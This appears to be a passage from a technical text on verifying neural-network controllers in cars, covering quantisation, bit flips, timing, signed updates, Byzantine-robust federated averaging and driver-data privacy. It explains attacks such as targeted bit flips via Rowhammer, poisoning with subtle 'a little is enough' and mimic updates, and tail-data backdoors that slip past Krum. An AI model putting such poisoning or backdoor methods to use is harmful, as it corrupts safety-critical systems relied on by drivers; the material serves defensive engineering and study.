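$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\, -128,\, 127\big)$$

The embedded chip rounds the output of every neuron and clamps it, cutting off anything outside the range. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) point out in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit networks.

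A small rounding error can invalidate a proven property when the output is close to a limit. Suppose the last step of a cruise controller multiplies the closing speed by −0.601 to get the acceleration. At 5 m/s the result is −3.005 m/s², which satisfies a requirement to stay below −3. A device that stores weights in steps of 1/64 rounds the weight to −38/64, or about −0.594, and the acceleration becomes about −2.97 m/s². The property the engineers proved no longer holds, even though an occupant would not notice the difference.

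Using more bits in a quantized network does not always help it satisfy a property. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) describes small classifiers in which whether some properties held depended on the number of bits, and several held only for numbers with very few bits. This may be because these properties were close to failing anyway, so any small change could make them hold or fail.

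One remedy is to verify the quantised network itself. Henzinger and colleagues translated every integer operation, including the rounding, into a logical formula and gave it to a solver. They tested this on a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters that reads handwritten digits. The solver settled all 99 robustness questions for the smallest changes to the image. For changes four times as large, it settled 54 of 97, while the best earlier method settled one. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar approach to the program code that implements a network.

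These checks are slow partly because most verifiers use straight-line bounds, which fit the two straight pieces of a ReLU better than the staircase it becomes after rounding. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete for a fixed number format, like the 3-SAT puzzles mentioned earlier and verification with exact arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than 3-SAT, when the length of the numbers can grow exponentially with the size of the problem description. This does not happen on an 8-bit chip.

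### Comparing the two versions

Engineers can also keep the proof about the original network $f$ and bound how far the quantised network $\hat f$ can stray from it. If they prove that

$$|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

then a proof that $f$ stays below $-3-\varepsilon$ also shows that $\hat f$ stays below −3. This is a form of equivalence checking. *ReluDiff* (2020), an early paper on comparing closely related networks, notes that engineers typically support the accuracy of compressed networks only with tests.

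*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes such a bound with zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre plus several terms that each vary between fixed limits. The method passes one zonotope through each network, adding a term wherever rounding introduces uncertainty, and then subtracts the two results. Debbas and colleagues tested it on ten of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits.

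For inputs within 0.012 of a test point, in scaled units, the more precise version of the method confined the difference to an interval 1.4 wide on average and took 94 milliseconds. For inputs within 0.102, the interval was 706 wide. Most of that width probably does not come from quantisation, because going from 6 to 10 bits at a radius of 0.074 changed the width by less than 0.3%. The method analyses the two networks separately, so it would give a wide interval even if it compared a network with itself.

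The small regions may still be enough for a cruise controller. If each of its four inputs has a scaled range of 1, about 43 regions fit along each input, or 3.4 million in total. At 94 milliseconds per region, one processor would need less than four days. The bounds might be too loose for some controllers, depending on their weights. Debbas and colleagues centred all their experiments on the same test point, so other regions could be harder.

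These tools handle networks without memory. The distress estimator is an echo state network, so a rounding error at one moment feeds into the next. A simple bound is available if the designer chooses the fixed random weights so that each step shrinks any difference between two internal states. If every step multiplies the old error by at most 0.9 and rounding adds at most 0.01, the error never exceeds

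$$0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.9^2 \times 0.01 + \dots = \frac{0.01}{1-0.9} = 0.1$$

The effect on the distress score is then at most 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of the output weights, plus the error from rounding those weights.

### The order of additions

A network that keeps its floating-point numbers can also behave differently from the proven model, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluating $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ is rounded to $2^{24}$. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Parallel chips may change the order from one run to the next.

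In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave when they detect the precision or order of operations used on a particular device. These networks fooled every verifier tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so the result matters most to a manufacturer that buys networks from a supplier it does not fully trust.

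Checking the actual program code would close this gap, but the tools are far from ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that even the most successful tools failed on a large majority of its benchmark. Integer code is easier to check because the order of addition does not affect the result, as long as the sums fit in the register. A sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers needs at most 27 bits, and chips typically provide 32. Quantisation therefore makes the network's behaviour on the chip more predictable, although it reduces accuracy.

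### Flipped bits

Cosmic radiation, ageing hardware or too low a voltage can flip a bit in memory. The damage depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01111110. Flipping the first of these gives 11111110, which changes the weight to $2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. A single weight that large can outweigh everything else in the network.

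Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps. With steps of 1/128, flipping the top bit turns 0.5 into −0.5. That error is large, but it is bounded, so the worst case can be calculated. If the internal state of the distress estimator always lies between −1 and 1, one flipped bit in an output weight changes the score by at most 1 if it is the top bit and by less than 0.01 if it is the lowest.

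For larger networks, researchers rely on fault injection, in which they flip bits on purpose and measure the effect. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) estimated that, in large image classifiers using 32-bit numbers, 40 to 50% of the parameters had a bit whose flip alone would make the network lose more than 10% of its accuracy. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) tested quantised networks, which store parameters as small integers. Flipping 100 random bits reduced one image classifier's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, but flipping 13 carefully chosen bits, out of 93 million, reduced it from 69.8% to 0.1%. Quantisation therefore protects well against accidental flips but poorly against an attacker who can choose the bits. Such an attacker may not need to open the car, because a program that reads some memory rows very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring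 rows, a technique called Rowhammer.

Formal methods can cover some changes to a network's weights. *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (2019) describes how to use a solver to check whether any change of up to $\delta$ in the weights can push an output across a limit. But a $\delta$ large enough to include a flip of the most significant bit would allow huge changes to every weight at once, and almost no network would pass the check.

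The usual protections include error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each word so that it can typically repair one flipped bit and detect two. The car can also compute a cryptographic hash of the stored weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit does, and compare it with the expected value. Neither measure detects an error the processor makes during a calculation. To catch those errors, safety chips often run the same work on two cores in lockstep while a circuit compares the results. Doing this for a large perception network would double the computing hardware, so designers may settle for checking that each layer's outputs stay within their normal range.

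### Late results

The safety filter assumes a fixed response time, so engineers need the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take for any input and hardware state. This time is easier to bound for an ordinary network because it performs nearly the same multiplications for every input. On a simple single-core processor, engineers can calculate the bound from the code and a model of the chip.

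Modern chips have several cores that share memory and the connections to it, so a program on one core can delay an unrelated program on another. *METrICS* (Girbal, Le Rhun and Saoud, 2018) measured this effect with a tool that CORDIS later listed among the results of the TEACHING project. The tool reads the processor's cycle counter before and after a piece of code and stores the values in shared memory. It transfers them only after the run, so the measurement itself causes little delay.

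One experiment timed a drone control application, first with four copies running one after another on one core and then with the copies on separate cores.

| Time for one drone | One core | Separate cores |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 16.76 ms | 16.99 ms |
| 75% of runs within | 16.76 ms | 17.02 ms |
| Longest observed | 19.56 ms | 33.92 ms |

The median time rose by about 1% and the longest by 73%, so a test that reported only typical times would not have revealed the problem. For the cruise filter, an extra 14 milliseconds of response time would add about 0.6 metres to the minimum gap of 39 metres, which is acceptable if the engineers know about it. However, the filter could miss a 20-millisecond deadline even though it met it in at least three quarters of the runs.

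The longest observed time also may not be the longest possible. Girbal and colleagues calculated that a full study of this one application, covering the different software arrangements, memory settings and hardware counters, would take 19.68 million runs. Other researchers have written programs to cause as much interference as possible. Some reported slowdowns of more than 300 times on commercial chips, although researchers who measured more carefully struggled to reproduce figures that large.

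Avionics engineers use such programs as a stress test. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) describes running them on the other cores while timing the software under test, and using hardware counters to confirm that they cause the intended load. If two tasks make each other miss deadlines, engineers can schedule them at different times. They can also give each program its own part of the shared cache, or reserve a share of the memory traffic for the critical one. Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025) built a tool that tests these two measures on real hardware, separately and together. The filter in the example car is small enough to have its own core and memory, which is probably the safest choice.

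### Models that keep learning

The distress estimator changes every night, so any proof about its weights is out of date the next morning. The simplest response is to freeze the parts that affect safety. In the example, the controller and the filter stay fixed, and the proof about them covers every possible distress score. Freezing only the early layers of a single network is less useful, because the output still depends on what the last layer learns.

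An echo state network is an exception, because its changing part is so simple. Only the output weights $w_i$ train, and each component of the internal state lies between −1 and 1 if the network uses a suitable function. Replacing the weights $w_i$ with $w_i'$ therefore changes the score by at most

$$|y' - y| \le \sum_i |w_i' - w_i|$$

With 100 output weights that each change by at most 0.001, the score changes by at most 0.1 for any heart rate and skin conductance. The car can check this in far less than a second before it accepts the new version. Bacciu and colleagues chose these networks because they are fast and because their fixed internal part makes it easier to learn new things without losing old ones. The easy check is another advantage. The check limits how much the score can change, but it does not show whether the new score is better.

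Re-verifying an ordinary network requires a tool such as VeryDiff, which tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) reports that, on aircraft networks, VeryDiff proved in 150 cases that the two networks' outputs stayed within a set distance of each other, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN. On digit classifiers the figures were 352 and 175, although α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples there. The changed networks were copies of the originals with some connections removed, and some had also been trained further. These changes resemble an update, but VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the weights move further apart.

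Each updated network should always be compared with the certified version, the one that has the full proof. If each night's network is only kept within 0.1 of the previous night's, it may be as much as 3 away from the certified version after a month. Comparing with the certified version also rejects improvements that change the output a lot, so a controller that needs such an improvement needs a new proof.

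Two classifiers with nearly equal outputs can still choose different labels. VeryDiff therefore guarantees only that the new network agrees with the old one wherever the old one's confidence is at least $\delta$. On a benchmark from particle physics, it proved this in 77 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved it in 18. For three networks, both tools succeeded only at a confidence of 99.99999%, which makes those guarantees nearly vacuous.

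Voting among several copies, as in TEACHING's consensus pattern, works well against independent faults. If each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But copies trained on the same misleading data make the same mistakes, so voting doesn't help. Voting also doesn't restore a proof that no longer applies.

Bacciu and colleagues planned to return drifting or attacked models to a certified version, which restores the proof if something detects the problem in time. Detection is hard for a distress estimator because nobody knows the correct score. The car could revert whenever the weights leave their permitted range, which it can check without knowing the correct score. After the switch, an echo state network needs some recent sensor readings to rebuild its internal state, so the car should use a neutral score in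 the meantime.

### Tampering

An attacker may replace the whole network. To prevent this, the manufacturer computes a hash of each update and signs the hash with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the update. The car should also refuse older versions, because an outdated network with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The signature only proves where the network came from, so the car will still install a network that was poisoned during training.

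Remote attestation lets the manufacturer check what software a car has loaded. The server sends a random number. Trusted hardware in the car hashes the loaded software, signs the hash together with the random number and returns the result. The random number prevents the car from replaying an old answer. This works well for the controller and the filter, whose hashes are known in advance. If a car adapts the distress estimator to its own driver, the server cannot predict the hash of the weights. The server can instead verify the fixed program that checks the weights against their limits.

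The program that does the checking also needs protection. It can run in a trusted execution environment, such as TEACHING's secure enclaves, which shuts out even the operating system. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the enclaves of Intel and AMD server processors. Battering RAM redirected memory accesses using a circuit board that cost about $50 and sat between the processor and a memory module. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded encrypted memory traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000 and recovered keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make a manipulated machine pass as genuine. The attacks exploited encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext.

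These attacks do not transfer directly to cars. The boards fit into server memory sockets, whereas the memory in a car's computer is usually soldered on. Many vehicle chips also use a different technology, Arm's TrustZone, which separates trusted software from other software but does not in itself encrypt external memory. An attacker who reaches the wires to that memory may therefore have less to overcome than in a server, and a car's owner has years of physical access. Keys are safer in a security module on the chip itself, because they never travel over those wires. Each car should also have its own key, so that an attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that car.

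### What engineers can check at each size

The distress estimator might have a hundred trained weights, and a perception network typically has millions. Some checks work equally well for both, because they treat the network as a file or a running program.

| Difference | Distress estimator | Perception network |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser numbers | A bound by hand, if the internal state forgets old errors | Mostly testing, since exact checks already struggled at 52,650 parameters |
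| Flipped bits | Hashes and error-correcting memory, plus a bound on the effect of a flip in an output weight | Hashes and error-correcting memory, but only fault injection for the effect |
| Late results | A calculated bound on an isolated core | Measurement under stress, without proof of the worst case |
| Continued learning | A check of the weight limits after every update | No general proof, so the network should stay frozen between releases |
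| Tampering | Signatures, and attestation of the program that checks the weights | Signatures and attestation of the whole network, if it is frozen |

The cruise controller has a few hundred neurons, so it is much closer in size to the estimator than to the perception network. Engineers can quantise it first and then prove the property about the quantised version that will run on the device, at least for small sets of inputs. They can also freeze it and run it on a dedicated core.

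## Poisoned updates in federated learning, and robust averaging

A correctly signed version of the distress estimator can still be poisoned, because the manufacturer computes it from updates that many cars send, and whoever controls one of those cars decides what it sends.

### Clients that may send anything

Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send the server anything. In the usual model, up to $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, and the server does not know which ones. The model treats broken and malicious clients alike, so it covers both a car with a loose electrode and one whose owner has rewritten its software. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which the Byzantine clients work together and know the server's rule and every honest update.

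Suppose six cars each propose a change to one weight of the estimator. Five honest cars send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04. The sixth car, the attacker, sends −20, and the average of all six becomes −2.47. The attacker can make the average equal any value $T$ by sending $6T - 5.2$. For an average of 5, it sends 24.8.

Adding honest cars does not solve the problem, because the attacker can send a larger update to outweigh them. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if a rule sums the updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client can make it produce any result. Federated averaging also weights each car's update by its number of examples, which an attacker can exaggerate if cars report that number themselves.

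### Rules that limit the damage

Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule whose result a minority of clients can change only a little. The simplest rules treat each weight of the model separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the proposed values for a weight and takes the middle one, or the mean of the two middle ones if the number of values is even. Here the sorted values are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $f = 1$ it drops −20 and 1.2, which also gives 1.0.

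Both rules are fast, but *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that their accuracy does not scale optimally with the number of weights. The median can also lose information from honest cars. If three cars send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for three weights, the median of each coordinate is 0, so no weight changes even though each car's update would have changed one.

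Another approach is to compare whole updates and pick one that is close to the others. The simplest version picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all others, but it fails against two attackers. Suppose one attacker joins the five honest cars and sends −100, which makes the average of the six updates −15.8. If a second attacker sends −15.8, the average of all seven is also −15.8. The server then picks the second attacker's update, because the average always has the smallest total squared distance.

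Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, ignores distant updates when it makes this comparison:

1. For each update, find the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. This sum is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score as the result, and discard all the others.

With six cars and $f = 1$, each update has three neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.02 and the update of −20 scores about 1,319, so Krum returns 1.0. Krum may still pick an attacker's update, but only if no honest update has a lower score. If $n > 2f+2$, at least one neighbour of the attacker's update is honest, so the attacker's update cannot be far from the honest updates.

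Krum discards nearly all the data, so engineers often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains a guarantee for a slightly altered version of Multi-Krum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum itself is robust. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in realistic cases.

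The server can also look for the $n-f$ updates that agree best and average those. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, measure the spread of each subset of $n-f$ updates by its variance in the direction where the updates vary most. They designed the rule for training with privacy noise, which adds its own error. Among the six cars, the five honest updates have a variance of 0.01, whereas every subset of five that contains −20 has a variance above 70. The rule therefore returns the honest average, 1.04. However, the number of subsets grows very quickly, reaching about 17 trillion with 100 cars and 10 attackers.

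A careful attacker would send a less obvious value than −20. In an attack called "a little is enough", the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates and sends a value slightly to one side of the mean, which here could be 0.94. The trimmed mean is then 1.01, almost as far from the honest average as with −20, but 0.94 looks like an ordinary update. If the attacker repeats this every night, the small errors can add up.

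### An exact criterion

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define robustness by comparing the rule's error with how much the honest clients disagree. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\big\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. The sum divided by $|S|$ is the variance within $S$. The condition has to hold for every $S$ because any $n-f$ of the clients might be the honest ones. If the honest clients all send the same update, the variance is zero and the rule must return that update exactly.

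No rule can make $\kappa$ arbitrarily small. Suppose that five of six cars send 0 and one sends 1. If the five are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the liar may be one of the five. The honest updates are then four zeros and a one, with an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16. The squared error is 0.04, so $\kappa$ must be at least 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. The same argument for any $n$ and $f$ gives

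$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

The table compares this limit with the published guarantees. The expressions for the four rules leave out constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Rule | $\kappa$ | With 10 attackers among 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 0.14 |
| Least-spread subset | $\frac{f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 0.14 |
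| Krum | $1+\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 1.13 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 1.27 |

For Krum and the median, $\kappa$ stays near 1 even with very few attackers, because these rules do not return the average of the updates even when all of them are honest. Allouah and colleagues fix this with nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, before applying the rule. This reduces $\kappa$ to the order of $f/n$, which is the best possible.

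### The error that remains

In training, the disagreement between honest clients becomes a permanent error. The theory covers a simplified form of federated learning in which each client sends its gradient, the direction in which its prediction error rises fastest. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients. Allouah and colleagues proved that after $T$ rounds with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, the average honest gradient $g$ at the final model satisfies

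$$\|g\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T}$$

where $C$ depends on the starting point and the shape of the error function. At an optimum $g$ is zero. Longer training shrinks only the second term. With the best possible $\kappa$, an error of order $(f/n)\,G^2$ remains.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that for every algorithm there are cases in which an error of this order remains, however long it runs. For the trimmed mean, when all clients draw their data from the same distribution, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives an error in which the attackers' part is proportional to their share of the clients divided by the square root of the number of examples per client. More driving data would therefore weaken the attack if all drivers were alike, but it does not remove the differences between drivers.

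It may also be impossible to find a finite $G$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two honest clients and one weight $\theta$, where one client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0. The variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They therefore allow the variance to grow with the average gradient, up to $G^2 + B^2\|g\|^2$. The price is a lower tolerance for attackers, whose share must satisfy

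$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

If $B = 0$, the server can tolerate any minority of clients sending poisoned updates. The limit falls to a third if $B = 1$ and a sixth if $B = 2$. A manufacturer that has only checked that most of its cars send honest updates may therefore have no guarantee.

The server picks cars at random each night, so the number of attackers among them also varies. Suppose that 10% of the fleet is hostile, the server picks 20 cars and the trimmed mean drops four values at each end. On about 4% of nights, or 16 nights a year, the selection includes five or more attackers. If they all send the same huge value, at least one survives the trimming and controls the result. Malinovskii (2026) addresses this in his thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, with a method called Byz-VR-MARINA-PP.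 The method clips the differences between successive gradients, and he proves that robustness is compatible with selecting only some clients in each round.

### The car from the icy road

In the next example, all six cars are honest. They propose updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, and the 3.0 comes from the only car that has driven on icy mountain roads. The plain average is 1.37. The four robust rules all give results close to the other five cars' updates, so the fleet learns almost nothing about ice. The trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 3.0 and returns 1.08, the median is 1.05, the least-spread subset gives 1.04 and Krum returns 1.0.

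These rules were designed to resist such updates, and the server cannot tell that this one is true. The honest average is 1.04 if the 3.0 is false, but 1.46 if the 0.9 is false instead. The server receives the same six numbers in both cases, so any value it returns will be wrong by at least 0.21 in one of them. Karimireddy and colleagues base their impossibility proof on the same problem, that the server cannot tell whether an odd update is an attack or a valuable source of specialised data.

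Nearest-neighbour mixing does not save the icy car's update either. It replaces the first five updates with 1.04 and the last with 1.46, and the trimmed mean of the result is 1.04. An aggregation rule can therefore have optimal worst-case robustness and still entirely ignore the car with the rarest experience. A second car with experience of ice would help, since trimming with $f = 1$ could not remove both updates, but a second false update would get through in the same way.

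Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect with 20 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits were much more common than others, each client held different digits, and nobody attacked. In a separate experiment with balanced data, 5 of 25 clients carried out a "mimic" attack by all copying one honest client. A filter cannot identify these updates as false, because an honest client sent the original. The table shows the percentage of test digits the final model classified correctly. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping shortens any update that lies too far from a starting guess.

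| Rule | No attack | No attack, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Karimireddy and colleagues explain that scores below 90% here correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. The median scores 80% even without an attack. A manufacturer that looked only at overall accuracy could miss that its estimator had never learned about ice.

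Their remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups, of two members in these experiments, before the robust rule is applied. The averages differ less from one another than the original updates do, so the rule discards less. However, one attacker can corrupt its group's average. Twenty-five clients form 13 groups, so five attackers can corrupt five averages, which raises the corrupted share of the rule's inputs from 20% to as much as 38%.

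Centred clipping did best, but its result depends on the limit chosen, as in the example of the six cars. With a starting guess of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the icy car's 3.0 counts as 1.5 and the result is 1.12. If an attacker sends −20 in place of the 3.0, it counts as 0.5 and the result is 0.95. With a limit of 2, the icy car's update counts in full and the result is 1.37, but the attacker can lower it to 0.70. The right limit depends on how much honest cars' updates differ, which the manufacturer can only estimate from updates that may include false ones.

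The impossibility result has an exception when a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero as training approaches that model, so honest clients agree more and more, and a persistent outlier becomes suspicious. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the permanent error then disappears if there are few enough attackers, and they argue that large neural networks typically satisfy the perfect-fit condition. It probably does not hold for a distress estimator with a hundred trained weights and labels as noisy as a driver's use of the brake.

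### Backdoors

A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, whereas the attacks described so far aim to make the model worse in general. For example, the estimator could return a distress score of 0 whenever the heart rate follows a particular unusual pattern but otherwise work normally, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor.

Averaging with honest updates dilutes an attacker's update. Near the end of training, honest updates are close to zero, so an attacker can overcome the dilution by sending a larger update. If the server averages ten cars equally, the attacker must send an update of about 3 to move a model weight by 0.3. The server can respond by clipping large updates. To avoid clipping, the attack in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) keeps the malicious model within a fixed distance of the current shared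 model during training.

They also choose inputs from the tails of the data, which occur but are very rare. In one of their experiments, an image classifier learned to label aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks. Few honest clients have such images, so their updates do little to correct the false label. The test data rarely contain them either, so measured accuracy hardly changes. Inputs that never occur would be less useful to the attacker, because a detector can recognise them more easily.

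Wang and colleagues inserted such backdoors in image, handwriting and text tasks when 0.5 to 1% of clients were hostile. The attacks got past clipping, added noise, Krum and Multi-Krum. With careful tuning, the attack was even stronger under Krum, presumably because once Krum selects the attacker's update, no honest update dilutes it. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their attacks defeat every defence. They prove that, under mild conditions, any model vulnerable to adversarial examples is also vulnerable to backdoors. They also prove that detecting a backdoor is as hard as solving 3-SAT in the worst case, although not every backdoor need be that hard to find.

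The $(f,\kappa)$ criterion gives little protection here because it limits how far the combined update is from the honest average, and a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights. Wang and colleagues found that stricter filtering also removes honest users with unusual data, and the icy car would be among the first removed. All the rules that compare updates also need access to each individual update, which secure aggregation prevents, although a car can prove that its hidden update has a small norm.

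The distress estimator has a better defence. With the weight limits from the earlier example, the cars' nightly check keeps the score within 0.1 of the certified version's for every input, even if an update contains a backdoor. If the following distance rises linearly with the score from 45 to 75 metres, a backdoor can change it by at most 3 metres, and the safety filter still enforces the minimum gap. A large perception network has no comparable limit, so if the fleet trained its distance estimator by federated learning, a backdoor could give the safety filter a wrong distance.

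### How many cars an attacker needs

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that realistic attackers control too few clients for poisoning to matter in production systems. This is plausible for a service with 100 million phones, where an attacker would have to control 500,000 phones to reach 0.5% of the clients. The argument is also stronger for attacks on overall accuracy than for backdoors on rare inputs, where honest clients have little data to counteract the attacker's updates.

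Vehicle fleets can be much smaller. In the example fleet of 100,000 cars, 0.5% is 500 cars, which would be hard but not impossible for an organised group to compromise. In a haulage company with 200 lorries, it is one lorry. If the server picks 20 lorries each night, that lorry takes part every tenth night on average, whereas a phone in a huge service may almost never be chosen. It is unclear whether one lorry would be enough, because Wang and colleagues measured their shares on other tasks. However, the number of clients alone does not rule out the attack in a fleet this small.

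Vehicles have some advantages over phones. An attacker can create fake phone accounts cheaply, but if the server accepts updates only from cars with their own secret keys, the attacker has to obtain real cars. Attestation can also show that a car is running the approved training program. Neither measure stops an owner from feeding false signals into a genuine sensor, for example by attaching the electrodes to something other than a person.

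Faults are probably more common than attacks, and they can affect more than a small percentage of clients. If 30 of the 200 lorries have the same defective skin sensor, 15% of the clients are Byzantine without any attacker, and their errors all point in the same direction. A compromised supplier could affect every vehicle, in which case no robust average helps.

### Testing a federated learner

The experiments above used digits, photographs and text. *Federated Learning for Cyber Physical Systems* (Quan, Pathirana and colleagues, 2025) lists road safety prediction and autonomous driving among the uses of federated learning. The experiments show which attacks to worry about but give little indication of how much harm they would do on the road, because a drop from 98% to 80% in digit recognition cannot be converted into a change in following distance.

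Engineers can reuse the attacks. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, offers a common benchmark for attacks and defenses. Karimireddy and colleagues published code that trains a digit classifier on unequal data and measures its accuracy under five attacks. These are "a little is enough", the mimic attack, sending the gradient with its sign reversed, training on swapped labels, and sending a scaled-down negative of the average honest gradient. The usual measure is accuracy over the whole test set, which suits attacks on general performance but can miss backdoors and lost accuracy on minority data.

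For the distress estimator, the manufacturer could replay recorded drives from a few hundred cars and turn some of them into attackers. It should vary the share of attackers, starting from zero, because the digit experiment showed that robust rules can do harm even without an attack. The results should include the error for each type of road and group of drivers, the largest change in the score on rare inputs, and the resulting change in following distance. The test should also include the icy car as an honest client and report its results separately.

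## What shared updates reveal, and how to limit it

Robust averaging requires the server to read each car's update. In the example fleet, an update to the distress estimator summarises one person's heart rate, skin conductance and braking, so anyone who can read it may be able to work out some of that data.

### What vehicle data reveal

People brake in recognisable ways. In *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues (2016) tried to tell 15 drivers apart using only readings from a car's internal network. According to Schneier's *Identifying People from their Driving Patterns*, 15 minutes of brake-pedal data identified the right driver about nine times in ten, and using 90 minutes of data or adding sensors raised this to every time. Identifying one driver among the fleet's 100,000 would be far harder, but this is enough to tell which member of a household was driving.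 Location records can be even more revealing, because a car is usually parked overnight at its owner's home.

A company that collects such data can misuse it without any attack. Steele (2026), in *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, reports that US states accused General Motors of illegally selling the behaviour and location data of nearly 10.3 million drivers. Engadget's *General Motors agrees to pay $220 million* adds that the company logged hard braking, speeding and late-night driving from 2016 to 2024, and that insurers raised premiums as a result. The example fleet's label for distress is close to hard braking.

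The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, also issued an order against General Motors. The order bans the company for five years from disclosing location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, the company must obtain consent before collecting data from connected vehicles, with some exceptions, and let consumers request deletion. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against General Motors and OnStar* (2025) dates the final approval to 14 January 2026.

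In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. A manufacturer needs a legal basis for using such information, may collect only what its stated purpose requires, and must build data protection into the design. Heart-rate data used to estimate distress probably count as health data, for which the most likely legal basis is explicit consent. Using them on a large scale also requires an impact assessment. The regulation does not apply to anonymous information, but it sets no numerical threshold for anonymity. Information is anonymous if no one could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use.

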